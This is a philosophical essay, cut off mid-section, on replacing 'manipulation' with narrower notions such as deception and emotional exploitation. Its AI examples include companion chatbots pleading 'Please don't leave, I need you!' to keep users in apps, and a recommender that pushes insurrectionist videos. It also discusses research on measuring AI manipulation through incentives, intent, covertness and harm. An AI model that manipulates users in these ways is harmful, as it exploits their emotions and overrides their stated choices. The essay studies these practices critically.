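# Replacing the concept of manipulation with more precise notions

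## What "manipulation" means and what it is to engineer a concept

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that most writers place somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Philosophers have argued about its exact definition since the late 1970s without settling it. Meanwhile, AI developers test their models for manipulation, companies forbid it in their policies, and legislators have written it into statutes. Some philosophers and lawyers respond by looking for a better definition. Others would rather use narrower concepts, such as deception, that are easier to define and perhaps to measure.

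Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends, partners or confidants, are an ordinary case. When a user says it is time to go, the chatbot may answer, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps, each after a short conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. They classed 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as containing emotional manipulation. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 adults talked to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. People who received the plea stayed for another 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for people who received a plain farewell.

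Most people would probably call the plea manipulative, but they could mean at least five different things by it.

They could mean that it is false. The software does not exist solely for one user, and it is doubtful that it needs anything. This is a complaint about deception, which is intentionally causing a false belief, by a false statement or otherwise. (Definitions written for AI systems vary the condition of intent.)

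They could mean bias exploitation, which is influencing a choice by relying on a predictable error or shortcut in judgment. The plea relies on people's habit of ending conversations politely, even with a machine that has no feelings to hurt. De Freitas and colleagues read a sample of the conversations that continued after the plea and found polite replies in 54.2% of them.

The problem may instead be guilt. Emotional exploitation means provoking or using an emotion that does not fit the situation, or that the person is poorly placed to resist, and guilt about closing an app looks like a good example. But guilt did not explain why participants kept talking. Anger partly explained the extra messages, and curiosity explained the success of a different reply, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell the user. The researchers suspect that guilt requires a relationship longer than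 15 minutes.

A fourth complaint is about control, since the user had announced a decision and the reply was an attempt to undo it. An autonomy violation is influence that wrongs a person by impairing or overriding their capacity to govern their own choices. It is less clear whether the reply had that effect, because across all the manipulative replies, 75.4% of the people in the sample who kept talking also repeated that they wanted to leave.

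Finally, harmful steering is moving a person's beliefs, preferences or conduct towards an outcome worse than a stated baseline, by any means. An extra 26 seconds is not much of a harm. The harm might be serious for a lonely person who meets such pleas every night, but we can't learn that from a single session.

The 37.4% figure mixes several of these complaints. De Freitas and colleagues define the tactics as emotional appeals that try to override a user's stated decision to leave by exploiting emotional vulnerability. But one of their six categories is continuing as if the user had not said goodbye, which need not involve emotion, and another is language of physical restraint. A company that wanted to lower its score would need to know which of these tactics its chatbot was using.

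The candidates to replace "manipulation" are five narrower concepts, or successor notions: deception, bias exploitation, emotional exploitation, autonomy violation and harmful steering. The list is reconstructed from many partial proposals, and no author seems to have proposed exactly these five as a set.

### Three models of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) introduces the subject with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to threaten or force her. He can still charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, or get her to doubt her own judgment. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation. But hardly anyone would apply the word to many other kinds of influence that fall between persuasion and coercion, such as dressing well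 for an interview or putting a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. A definition therefore has to identify what distinguishes Irving's tactics from influences like these. Philosophers have mostly given one of three accounts of the difference.

On one model, manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's reason. The pure case would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking, though such advertisements probably do not work. Few everyday tactics resemble that, so most defenders of the model want something weaker. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Moti Gorin does not require the influence to be hidden, and describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo holds that the manipulator uses a person's rational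 capacities to undermine her efforts to respond to her reasons. The chatbot's plea is hardly hidden, so it fits Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition badly. It fits Gorin's better, since the chatbot would presumably have pleaded however good the user's reason for leaving was.

The trickery model broadens the idea of deception, which is tricking someone into a faulty belief. On this model, manipulation is tricking someone into a faulty state of some kind, which may be a belief, a desire, an emotion or a pattern of attention. In Robert Noggle's influential 1996 version, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice, and emotions ought to suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, and Iago does so to Othello in all three ways. Defenders of the model disagree about whose standard determines whether a state is faulty.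 Noggle and Claudia Mills, who speaks of bad reasons disguised as good ones, hold that the manipulator must regard the reason or the emotion as faulty. Jason Hanna thinks that it must be faulty in fact. The difference matters for the plea because a chatbot may have no view about how guilty its user ought to feel.

Other writers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about medical consent in 1986, imagine a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient is not convinced and could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but refusing would be awkward. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail work in the same way, by making the choice the manipulator dislikes more unpleasant. So does the plea, if it is unpleasant to walk away from something that claims to need you. Most people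 who write about pressure say only that some manipulation takes this form, so the pressure model offers only a sufficient condition for manipulation.

All three models have well-known counterexamples, and that is a large part of the case for trying something other than one more definition.

### Analysing a concept and engineering one

Most of this work is conceptual analysis. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) describe how a philosopher breaks a concept into simpler conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, and then tests the conditions against real or imagined cases. If competent speakers would call nagging manipulation but the proposed definition excludes it, the definition is wrong. The evidence consists of intuitions about when the word applies. Jongepier and Klenk caution that there may be no set of conditions to find, and that the intuitions may be peculiar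 to philosophers from rich Western societies.

Conceptual engineering means assessing the concepts we use and designing better ones for a stated purpose. Cappelen and Plunkett (2018), in *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, also count putting the improvements into practice as part of the work. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, compares it to bridge building, where engineers put up new structures as well as repairing old ones. He thinks designing a concept is fairly easy but getting other people to use it is very hard.

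The two methods treat a counterexample differently. An engineer can accept that people call nagging "manipulation" and still recommend a concept that leaves nagging out, provided that the narrower concept serves its purpose better. The omission is then a drawback to weigh against the gains. This makes proposals harder to refute, which is not entirely good, because almost any definition can look successful unless the engineer states the concept's purpose in advance.

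Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of what makes a replacement good. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he called the procedure explication, and he set four requirements for the new concept:

- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one. Considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other precise concepts.
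- Fruitfulness: it helps in formulating many general statements, such as empirical laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap's example was the concept of fish. In ordinary speech, the word once covered more or less any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales because they could say far more that was true and general about the remaining animals. This justified making the concept less similar to the ordinary one. Whether the same holds for manipulation is an open question because, as the philosopher Amie Thomasson points out, Carnap was thinking of concepts that have to function in scientific theories. The concept of manipulation has something like a scientific use in tests of chatbots, but not when one friend accuses another of it.

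Sally Haslanger, who works on gender and race, asks more broadly what we want a concept to do for us. She proposed defining "woman" in terms of social subordination, because she thought a concept that picks out oppression would help people fight it. Critics such as Katharine Jenkins objected that the definition seems to exclude trans women. So a concept chosen for one purpose can fail people who need the word for another. People also use "manipulation" for different purposes. A doctor or judge may want to know whether someone's consent was valid, a regulator which sales practices to forbid, an AI lab which outputs to train away, and someone who receives a plea whether to be angry about it.

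### Repair, split, retire

According to Cappelen and Plunkett, someone who finds a defect in a concept can live with the defect, improve the concept, replace it for certain purposes, or abandon it. Proposals for changing the concept of manipulation would repair it (keep the term but redefine it), split it (replace the term with several narrower ones), or retire it (stop using the term).

Philosophy of mind offers a precedent for splitting a concept. In 1995 Ned Block argued that "consciousness" was a mongrel concept, and he separated access consciousness (roughly, the availability of information for reasoning and action) from phenomenal consciousness (what an experience is like for the person having it). Philosophers kept using the word "consciousness" anyway. Chalmers thinks we should usually keep both the old concept and the new ones, because a concept that is useless for one role may be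 fine for another. On this view, a laboratory could adopt the five narrower notions for its tests while everyone else kept talking about manipulation.

Anyone who repairs or splits a concept also has to choose a word for the result. A new word avoids confusion, but people are slow to adopt it, and it lacks the established roles of an old one. In Chalmers's example, legislators could have given same-sex couples a new status called "civil union", but that name lacks the associations and legal roles of "marriage". A redefined "manipulation" would keep the disapproval that people already attach to the word, whereas "bias exploitation" would start without it.

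### The objection that a new concept changes the subject

P. F. Strawson made the standard objection in a 1963 discussion of Carnap. If someone wants to understand an ordinary concept and a philosopher gives her an exact scientific substitute, Strawson thought, the philosopher has done something "utterly irrelevant", because the substitute answers a different question. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe the worry as one about an objectionable break in the topic. It applies readily to manipulation. If a parent asks whether a chatbot is manipulating her son and the developer replies that 2% of its statements are false, the reply doesn't answer her question, even if the figure is correct.

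Eklund, in *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy*, thinks the objection that conceptual engineering changes the topic has little force in general. Changing the topic is bad only if one of our purposes is, or ought to be, to say something about the old topic, and the old question may not have been the right one to ask. Chalmers likewise accepts that proposals to introduce a new word often change the subject, but thinks the new subject is worth discussing. A more conciliatory reply is that if the new concept serves the purpose for which people needed the old one, it still addresses their concerns despite the change in definition. *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (*Mind*, 2022) defends a version of this reply, but also cautions that greater precision does not in general give people a reason to accept an engineered concept, so one has to look at what the concept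 is for. *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018) makes the related argument that the objection fails whenever the original concept persists through the proposed changes.

The appeal to purpose seems right, but it depends on identifying the purpose correctly. If the parent wanted to know whether her son believes false things because of the chatbot, a good measure of deception is enough, and the word "manipulation" doesn't matter much. But that measure wouldn't show whether someone is treating him as a thing to be operated, which may be what she wanted to know. Eklund's reply also works better for researchers, who can choose their questions, than for a judge who has to apply a statute with "manipulative" in it.

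### Four tests for a replacement

Carnap's requirements, Haslanger's question and Strawson's objection suggest four tests for any set of successor notions.

We can test coverage by applying Carnap's criterion of similarity to the successor notions as a whole. An uncovered case is one that competent speakers call manipulation but that no successor notion captures. Nagging is an obvious candidate, since a nagger may say nothing false and hide nothing. A few uncovered cases are tolerable, just as it was tolerable to stop counting whales as fish, but it would be worse if the uncovered cases were typical examples of manipulation.

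A concept is measurable if different people who look at the same conversation reach the same verdict and know what further evidence would change it. De Freitas and colleagues report that the two people who sorted the chatbots' farewells agreed very closely, scoring from 0.91 to 1 depending on the app, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both had co-written the study and worked out the categories themselves, so people new to the categories might agree less. They were also judging wording, which is a different kind of task from judging whether a reply impaired someone's autonomy.

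To be useful in law, a notion has to pick out conduct that a claimant or regulator can prove, that a company can recognise beforehand in its own product, and that there is good reason to prohibit or compensate people for. The plea might satisfy a precise definition of emotional exploitation and still be too trivial for a court.

The last test is moral force. Saying that Irving manipulated Tonya normally criticises him, though philosophers disagree about whether the criticism is part of the concept's meaning, as it is with "cruel". A successor notion that only describes what happened could leave people unable to say what was wrong with it. Allen Wood would not regard this as much of a loss. He prefers to use words like "manipulation" neutrally, because a critic then has to identify the facts that make the conduct bad and cannot rely on the word to condemn it.

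## The argument against a single concept, and the proposals it has produced

The philosophers who doubt that anyone will ever define manipulation don't set out a whole argument for replacing the concept, but their remarks fit together as follows:

1. No definition of manipulation covers the cases that people call manipulation and leaves out the rest.
2. That is because the cases have no feature in common.
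3. A term whose cases have no common feature can't support uniform measurement or a uniform moral judgment.
4. So narrower terms, each of which does pick out a common feature, should replace it.

There is good evidence for the first step, and less for each of the others.

### Why definitions keep failing

The most popular definition of manipulation is that it either bypasses or subverts a person's reason. Cohen (2025) considers these two parts separately in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation.

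Bypassing reason isn't sufficient for manipulation. Wearing smart clothes to a job interview makes an impression without any argument, but it isn't normally manipulative, because that is how people dress for interviews. The same is true of smiling at a clerk, or laughing at someone's joke to show that you are no longer angry. Cohen thinks the problem extends to language. "Go on, do as you said!" may be an order, a plea or a sneer, and listeners work out which it is from the tone and the setting, which are not reasons for anything. If influence through such cues were enough for manipulation, everyone who spoke would be manipulating someone.

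Manipulation does not have to subvert reason either. Cohen borrows an example from Moti Gorin, in which Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and that he would have no reason to go on with a meaningless life. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against the existence of God and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning works as it should throughout, and James need not have said anything he thought was false. Yet James was plainly using the arguments to bring about Jacques's death.

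Gorin proposes a definition of manipulation that covers James. A manipulates B into doing something if A influences B deliberately and without coercion, and one of four further conditions holds. The first is that A thinks B lacks sufficient reason to do it. The second is that A thinks B has sufficient reason, but A is not moved by that reason. The third is that A is moved by that reason but leads B to act on a different one. The fourth is that A uses a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music or a default setting. James meets the first or the second condition, depending on whether he thinks Jacques would have good reason to die.

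Cohen gives counterexamples in both directions. A teacher may knowingly give beginners an inaccurate explanation because they couldn't yet follow the accurate one. That seems to meet the first condition, but it is ordinary teaching. A friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder meets the fourth condition, because it doesn't track reasons, but it isn't manipulative either. In a third example, Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree because it is her best option. He plans to take one too, and he knows that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and a dull voice. Cohen thinks this is manipulative, although Michael has no ulterior motive and offers a good reason. Gorin could answer that a dull voice is itself a means of influence that doesn't track reasons, so this example is less convincing than the pat on the shoulder.

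Another of Cohen's objections applies to definitions in general. Suppose David tells Dina that she should go to a party because she would meet useful people there. This is true, but he is really hoping that her friend will come along. His motive would hardly matter if Dina had asked him for advice, but it would matter a good deal if he had sought her out, knowing that she liked him. Gorin's definition doesn't include who started the conversation, so readers who judge the two versions correctly are relying on an understanding of manipulation that they had before they read it.

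Robert Noggle's trickery account handles the pat on the shoulder better, because a pat need not give anyone a faulty belief or emotion. Cohen's counterexample is a beggar who watches a family and approaches the father only once they have entered an expensive chocolate shop. With his hand in his pocket and his children beside him, the father gives. He usually prefers to donate to organisations, but he isn't against giving to individuals, and he has acted on his own values. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him, even though none of his beliefs or feelings is faulty. Interview clothes are the opposite problem for Noggle, as he partly concedes, because the interviewer doesn't have good grounds for the favourable impression they create.

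One could also join the models with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, definitions of this kind fit the variety of cases much better, but they do not explain why people use one word for two such different things.

All these counterexamples rest on somebody's sense of when the word applies. Cohen expects readers to reject a few of his, and he says he wants to show the difficulties rather than refute anyone. Some readers will think the beggar merely chose his moment well. Still, the critics haven't needed far-fetched stories to find problems with the definitions, and the problems have lasted for about fifty years. A conceptual engineer might accept these problems unless the cases turned out to be too different to belong under one concept.

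### Do the cases have anything in common?

In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver called the attempt to analyse the concept of manipulation a "fruitless endeavour", as Jongepier and Klenk report. But Kligman and Culver also offered their own account, on which influence becomes manipulative when A stops trying to convince B in good faith and instead puts calculated pressure on what A takes to be the "manipulable features" of B's motivation. This account relies heavily on the word "manipulable", so it may illustrate their pessimism as much as it qualifies it.

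Felicia Ackerman gave a more exact diagnosis in 1995, arguing that "manipulation" is combinatorially vague. A term is vague in this sense, which she took from William Alston, when many conditions bear on whether it applies but no one can say sharply which combinations of them are enough. Her conditions for manipulation include deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation. She held that none of them is sufficient or necessary on its own.

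If Ackerman is right about every condition anyone might add to her list, the first two steps of the argument are true. But the second doesn't follow from the first. A definition has to give conditions that are together necessary and sufficient, so every definition could fail even if all cases of manipulation shared a feature, as long as other kinds of influence had it too. For example, most philosophers think that every manipulator intends to influence someone, but everyone who gives honest advice also intends to do that.

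Past failures don't show that the next definition will fail, either. In his Mistake Account (2025), Noggle proposes that all manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Under pressure, it is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, as when someone gives in to nagging he knows he should resist. Cohen criticises an earlier version of this theory with an example from Anne Barnhill. A couple are discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants, and that parent calls out to ask the children whether they would like to go. Once the children cheer, disappointing them would be worse than going camping, so the reluctant parent gives in without making any mistake. Noggle's defenders would have to argue either that this wasn't manipulation or that the parent did make a mistake.

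Cohen thinks the definitions fail because the people proposing them are looking for the wrong kind of thing. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), he argues that people mix rational persuasion with other kinds of influence so thoroughly that it makes little sense to define manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion. Most of the mixtures are unremarkable. But when certain features of the influence change enough, observers begin to see one person as operating another like a machine. Cohen calls this metaphor "mechanification" and holds that it is part of the concept of manipulation. So many features matter, in so many combinations, that we have to rely on perception instead of a formula.

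The next chapter of his book, *Manipulation: The Anatomy* (2025), lists ten criteria that affect whether people see an influence in this way:

- the kind of intention behind it
- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
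- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little influence of that sort people expect in the situation

None of the ten is necessary, but the more of them an act meets, the closer it comes to the prototype of manipulation. The last one explains the case of interview clothes fairly well, because everyone expects candidates to dress up. The companion chatbot's "Please don't leave, I need you!" probably meets several, because it appeals to a vulnerability, it serves the company more than the user, and few people expect an app to object when they close it. But it is debatable whether software can have the relevant kind of intention.

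If Cohen is right, his account explains why people recognise manipulation easily but define it badly. It also identifies something the cases share, since observers see all of them through the same metaphor. But this doesn't help much when observers disagree. Suppose a company's engineers see the plea as a friendly flourish, while a regulator sees it as pulling the user's strings. They can go through the ten criteria together, but Cohen gives them no rule for weighing the criteria against each other, and he thinks there isn't one.

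### Whether a vague concept can still be useful

Jongepier and Klenk think that manipulation has clear central cases, such as Iago's treatment of Othello, and that people can study it without agreeing about its borders. They compare it to mountains, which have no exact defining conditions and shade off into hills, though geologists still study them and climbers still climb them. They adapt this comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, who made it about epiphanies. Someone who gives this reply can accept that no definition fits, and even that the cases have no common feature, but denies the third step, that such a term can't support measurement or moral judgment.

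Jongepier and Klenk themselves offer some support for the argument about moral judgment. They point out that if no element is present in every case of manipulation, no single moral reason can count against every case. That seems right, but we could still presume that manipulation is wrong, since this requires only that most cases are wrong for some reason or other. We would no longer be able to explain why a particular act was wrong just by calling it manipulation.

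Some philosophers think we can do without that kind of explanation. Sophie Gibert, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill's advice for applied ethics, also cited there, is often to identify the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulation, and then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. This procedure comes close to splitting the concept, although it doesn't require replacing the word "manipulation".

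Manipulation is harder to measure without a definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give two reasons why researchers had done little work on the subject: the available definitions are too vague to implement or too hard to transfer between kinds of system, and tests are difficult to run. To study a recommender system in use, for instance, outsiders need permission from the company that owns it, and companies rarely allow research that might embarrass them. Narrower terms would help with the first obstacle but not the second.

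Researchers can also measure something that has no necessary feature. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine listed symptoms, including either low mood or loss of interest. No single symptom is necessary, yet psychiatrists use the diagnosis to choose treatments and run trials. However, two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Similarly, if a manipulation score were built from Cohen's ten criteria, two chatbots could get the same score for quite different conduct, and their developers would need different remedies. This is a good reason to measure the criteria separately, but not to give up the overall score, which might still help a regulator decide where to look first.

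The last step of the argument works only if the narrower terms don't have the same defect. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, complains of a "significant lack of agreement" on what "deception" means as well as "manipulation", and philosophers are hardly closer to agreeing about autonomy. If disputes over its definition were enough to disqualify a term, they would disqualify several of the proposed replacements too. This objection doesn't apply to the more modest argument that a narrower term is worth adopting for a given purpose if people can agree more closely about when it applies, and if what it picks out matters for that purpose. But someone still has to show that each term meets both conditions, which the failure of definitions of manipulation doesn't establish.

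### Banning the word

Cohen (2023) also warns that people may argue past each other about the ethics of manipulation because they mean different things by the word. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, asks what philosophers are disagreeing about when they dispute its meaning. They might be trying to report ordinary usage, their own intuitions, or the view of the majority, in which case a survey would do better. Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks that defining such a term resembles interpretation as the philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin understood it. For Dworkin, an interpreter of the law tries both to fit the existing material and to show it in its best light. On this view, a dispute about the definition may be partly about which concept is worth having.

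In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about a word by barring the word and asking whether the two sides can still find a sentence to disagree about. If they can, that sentence expresses at least part of what they were really arguing about.

Cohen and Noggle give opposite verdicts on the following case. A passer-by asks a man called Smith whether a street leads to the market. Smith knows, but he doesn't want a conversation, so he says "No clue!" Noggle regards all deception as manipulation, so on his view Smith has manipulated the passer-by. Cohen thinks he hasn't, because Smith took no interest in how the passer-by's mind worked and only wanted to get rid of him. Without the word "manipulation", both can say that Smith lied, that the passer-by now has a false belief, and that Smith wasn't trying to control him. Their only remaining dispute,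 if they have one, would be about whether lying to people and controlling them are wrong for the same reason.

The test can also expose a disagreement that the shared word had hidden. A cafeteria manager puts the salad at eye level so that more customers will choose it. Noggle calls this manipulation, and Cohen seems willing to do the same. But if they have to describe the case without the word, they disagree about whether the customers are reasoning well. Noggle thinks that people who choose the salad because of its position fall short of a standard of rationality, since the position is irrelevant to whether they should eat it. Cohen thinks they behave sensibly, because nobody can attend to everything and a short lunch break is not worth spending on a search for slightly tastier food. This is a real disagreement about what good reasoning requires, and psychologists could contribute to it.

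In the case of Jacques and James, everyone can agree that the arguments were good, that Jacques understood them, and that James wanted him dead. They may still disagree about whether James wronged Jacques by the way he influenced him, or only by trying to bring about his death. Those who object only to the attempt on his life will think that "harmful" captures the important part of the case, while those who object to the influence itself will want a term for using a person's own reasoning against him.

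Chalmers's test therefore gives some support to having narrower terms, since people who set "manipulation" aside need other words to continue their argument. But the test bars the word only during the argument. Once a couple have worked out that one of them lied and the other sulked, they may go back to accusing each other of manipulation, perhaps with better reason than before.

### Repairing the concept so that it covers machines

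Jessica Pepp and her co-authors keep the concept and change one of its conditions. They summarised their paper *Manipulative Machines* for general readers in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). Their example is an imaginary Instagram algorithm, which an engineer builds to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest people. It estimates interest from viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos that urge insurrection, and advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't stop watching. Most philosophers who work on manipulation think that a manipulator must intend, consciously or not, to get the target to do something. The algorithm has no intentions, and the engineer did not intend this result, yet something seems to have manipulated at least the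 second group.

There are three ways to respond. We could keep the old concept and say that people who complain of manipulative algorithms are speaking loosely about the humans behind them, but this doesn't fit the case of the engineer. We could admit that we don't really know what we mean by the complaint. Or we could revise the concept so that manipulation doesn't require intention, as Pepp and her co-authors do.

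Simply dropping the requirement of intention would make manipulators of people who have done nothing. Suppose Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks very like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but nobody would say that the stranger manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors therefore add an explanatory condition. On their account, a feature or a piece of behaviour is manipulative only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why it is there. The algorithm meets this condition, since it recommends the videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose, but the stranger doesn't, because the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger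 looks that way.

The condition deals with Daniel's case, but wearing smart clothes to an interview appears to satisfy it. Smart clothes tend to influence interviewers without engaging their reason, which is partly why candidates wear them. To exclude this case, Pepp and her co-authors would need a narrower account of bypassing reason, which philosophers have had trouble finding.

Their revision is meant to help people assign responsibility. If an algorithm can manipulate, we can ask whether the company took enough care before releasing it, without having to find an engineer with bad intentions. A critic who insists that manipulation requires intention could still accept that the algorithm kept people watching against their better judgment and that the company should have tested it first. By Chalmers's test, her disagreement with Pepp and her co-authors would then be about the word "manipulation".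 The revision would still matter in practice, because laws and company policies forbid manipulation by name, and a company therefore has a stake in whether its algorithm can manipulate.

### Dividing the concept

Carroll and colleagues are also concerned with systems that influence people in ways the designers never intended. They describe four axes along which possible notions of manipulation differ and review ways to measure each, but they don't choose a definition.

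- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to change someone's behaviour or beliefs if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, for relevant facts about its environment, and for the reward. There is an incentive to control something, such as a user's mood, when a path leads from the decisions through the mood to the reward. A recommender that maximises the sum of its rewards over many posts has an incentive to change the user now if this makes later rewards easier to get. It can be hard to decide which nodes and arrows belong in the diagram.
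- **Intent.** This axis separates systematic influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, and they say that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. On one proposal, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done otherwise, and had no option with higher expected utility according to its own model of the world. With a language model, researchers may not be able to find out what that model of the world is.
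- **Covertness.** Influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask them, but people may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.
- **Harm.** A common test is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. The answer depends on the baseline for comparison, and some apparent manipulation is beneficial, such as making organ donation the default.

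The axes make it easier to say what is wrong with a particular system. If a company trains its companion chatbot to keep users in the app, the chatbot has an incentive to plead with them, and the company can remove that incentive. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since a poorly trained system may never act on it. A system might also manipulate someone without an incentive, either by chance or because it has learned to imitate manipulative text.

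Only one of these axes, harm, has a close counterpart among the five successor notions. Incentives and intent concern why the system behaves as it does, which matters to a developer but may not interest the person trying to close the app. Covertness overlaps with deception but isn't the same thing, and no axis separates exploiting a bias from exploiting an emotion. Carroll and colleagues present the axes as things a definition of manipulation might include, not as replacements for the word. They say the lack of an agreed definition is one reason we can't rule out that AI systems are learning to manipulate people.

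Sunstein accepts more than one definition of manipulation. He doubts that a single one will "exhaust the territory", and he promises two quite different accounts while granting that there are others. His examples include a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night without mentioning $90 in compulsory fees, and a father who wants a visit and reminds his adult child that he may not live much longer. In earlier work from 2016, Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Cohen observes that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing conventions, so the definition relies on the same background understanding that Cohen found missing from Gorin's. Sunstein thinks the vagueness of "sufficiently" is appropriate. He also wants a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and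 he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. He therefore keeps the concept and refines it, while allowing the definition to change with the purpose it serves.

Jongepier and Klenk suggest dividing the concept more thoroughly, at least for moral questions. If manipulation is anything that resembles doing x, y or z, we can ask whether each is wrong, and we may get different answers. They suggest that sulking to get your way is always bad, whereas comforting a friend is fine, though both are arguably manipulative. We can then criticise someone for sulking without first settling the boundaries of manipulation. But this works only if the wrong lies in the separate acts. A person who charms, sulks and exaggerates by turns, choosing whichever is most likely to work that day, may be doing something worse than the three acts added together.

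Klenk, who elsewhere describes manipulation as a kind of careless influence, separates manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022). Manipulative behaviour is something an influencer does, while manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains, in a sense he specifies. Since technology can make injustices possible, it can manipulate us. The distinction seems useful for cases like the Instagram algorithm, where it is easier to say that something has happened to the viewers than to find a person who did it to them. It also means that even a complete list of tactics might leave out part of what people complain of when they say that someone has manipulated them.

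Pepp and her co-authors repair the concept, and Sunstein repairs it in more than one way. Jongepier and Klenk divide it for moral evaluation, and Carroll and colleagues divide it for measurement. None of these proposals would retire the word. Even Kligman and Culver, who thought analysis fruitless, went on using it. Pepp and her co-authors raise the possibility that talk of manipulative machines is confused, but only to avoid that conclusion.

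## Deception as a replacement

Deception is the most familiar of the five successor notions. People accuse each other of it in daily life, and consumer law prohibits some forms of it. It also seems easier to define than manipulation.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Sunstein quotes two definitions of a lie. Arnold Isenberg defines a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe and makes in order to get someone else to believe it. Thomas Carson defines it as a deliberate false statement that the speaker warrants to be true, which means roughly that he gives his word for it. The two definitions give different results for a man who blames a late train for his absence, thinks he is making this up, and later learns that the train really was late. He lied by Isenberg's definition but not by Carson's, because what he said was true.

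Neither definition covers honest mistakes. Sunstein recalls that his father's construction company used to get visits from a man from a nearby mental hospital, who would hand over large cheques and say he had enough money to cover them. This was false, but he presumably believed it, so he wasn't lying.

Misleading people means leading them to a false belief. People can do this by accident or on purpose, and with true or false statements. Deception is misleading people on purpose. It has to succeed, so a liar whom nobody believes hasn't deceived anyone.

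Sunstein gives three examples of deception without a false statement. A company sells a "natural pain medication" by citing dozens of real, satisfied customers, although there is no evidence that the product helps anyone. A seller advertises an airline ticket for "just $199" and doesn't mention fees that bring the cost to $299. A homeowner tells a naive buyer that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need many in the next six months.

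To decide whether the homeowner deceived the buyer, we have to find out what the buyer believed, whether it was false, and whether the homeowner meant him to believe it. The buyer can tell us what he believed, and a surveyor can tell us about the house. We have to infer the intention from what the homeowner knew and stood to gain. People may still disagree, but they know what evidence would help. By contrast, if someone says that Irving gave Tonya a faulty feeling of guilt, no expert can establish how guilty she ought to feel. This is the main reason to think deception is the strongest candidate.

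Like "manipulation", the word "deception" carries disapproval, and people make similar exceptions for both. Sunstein's mother told his father that the doctors had found nothing serious, although she knew he had a brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein thinks deception is generally wrong, but he doesn't know whether she was wrong to deceive him.

### Manipulation without deception

If all manipulation were deception, the other four notions would be unnecessary. Robert Goodin, Alan Ware, Tom Beauchamp and others have treated manipulation as essentially deceptive. Cohen offers three counterexamples to this view.

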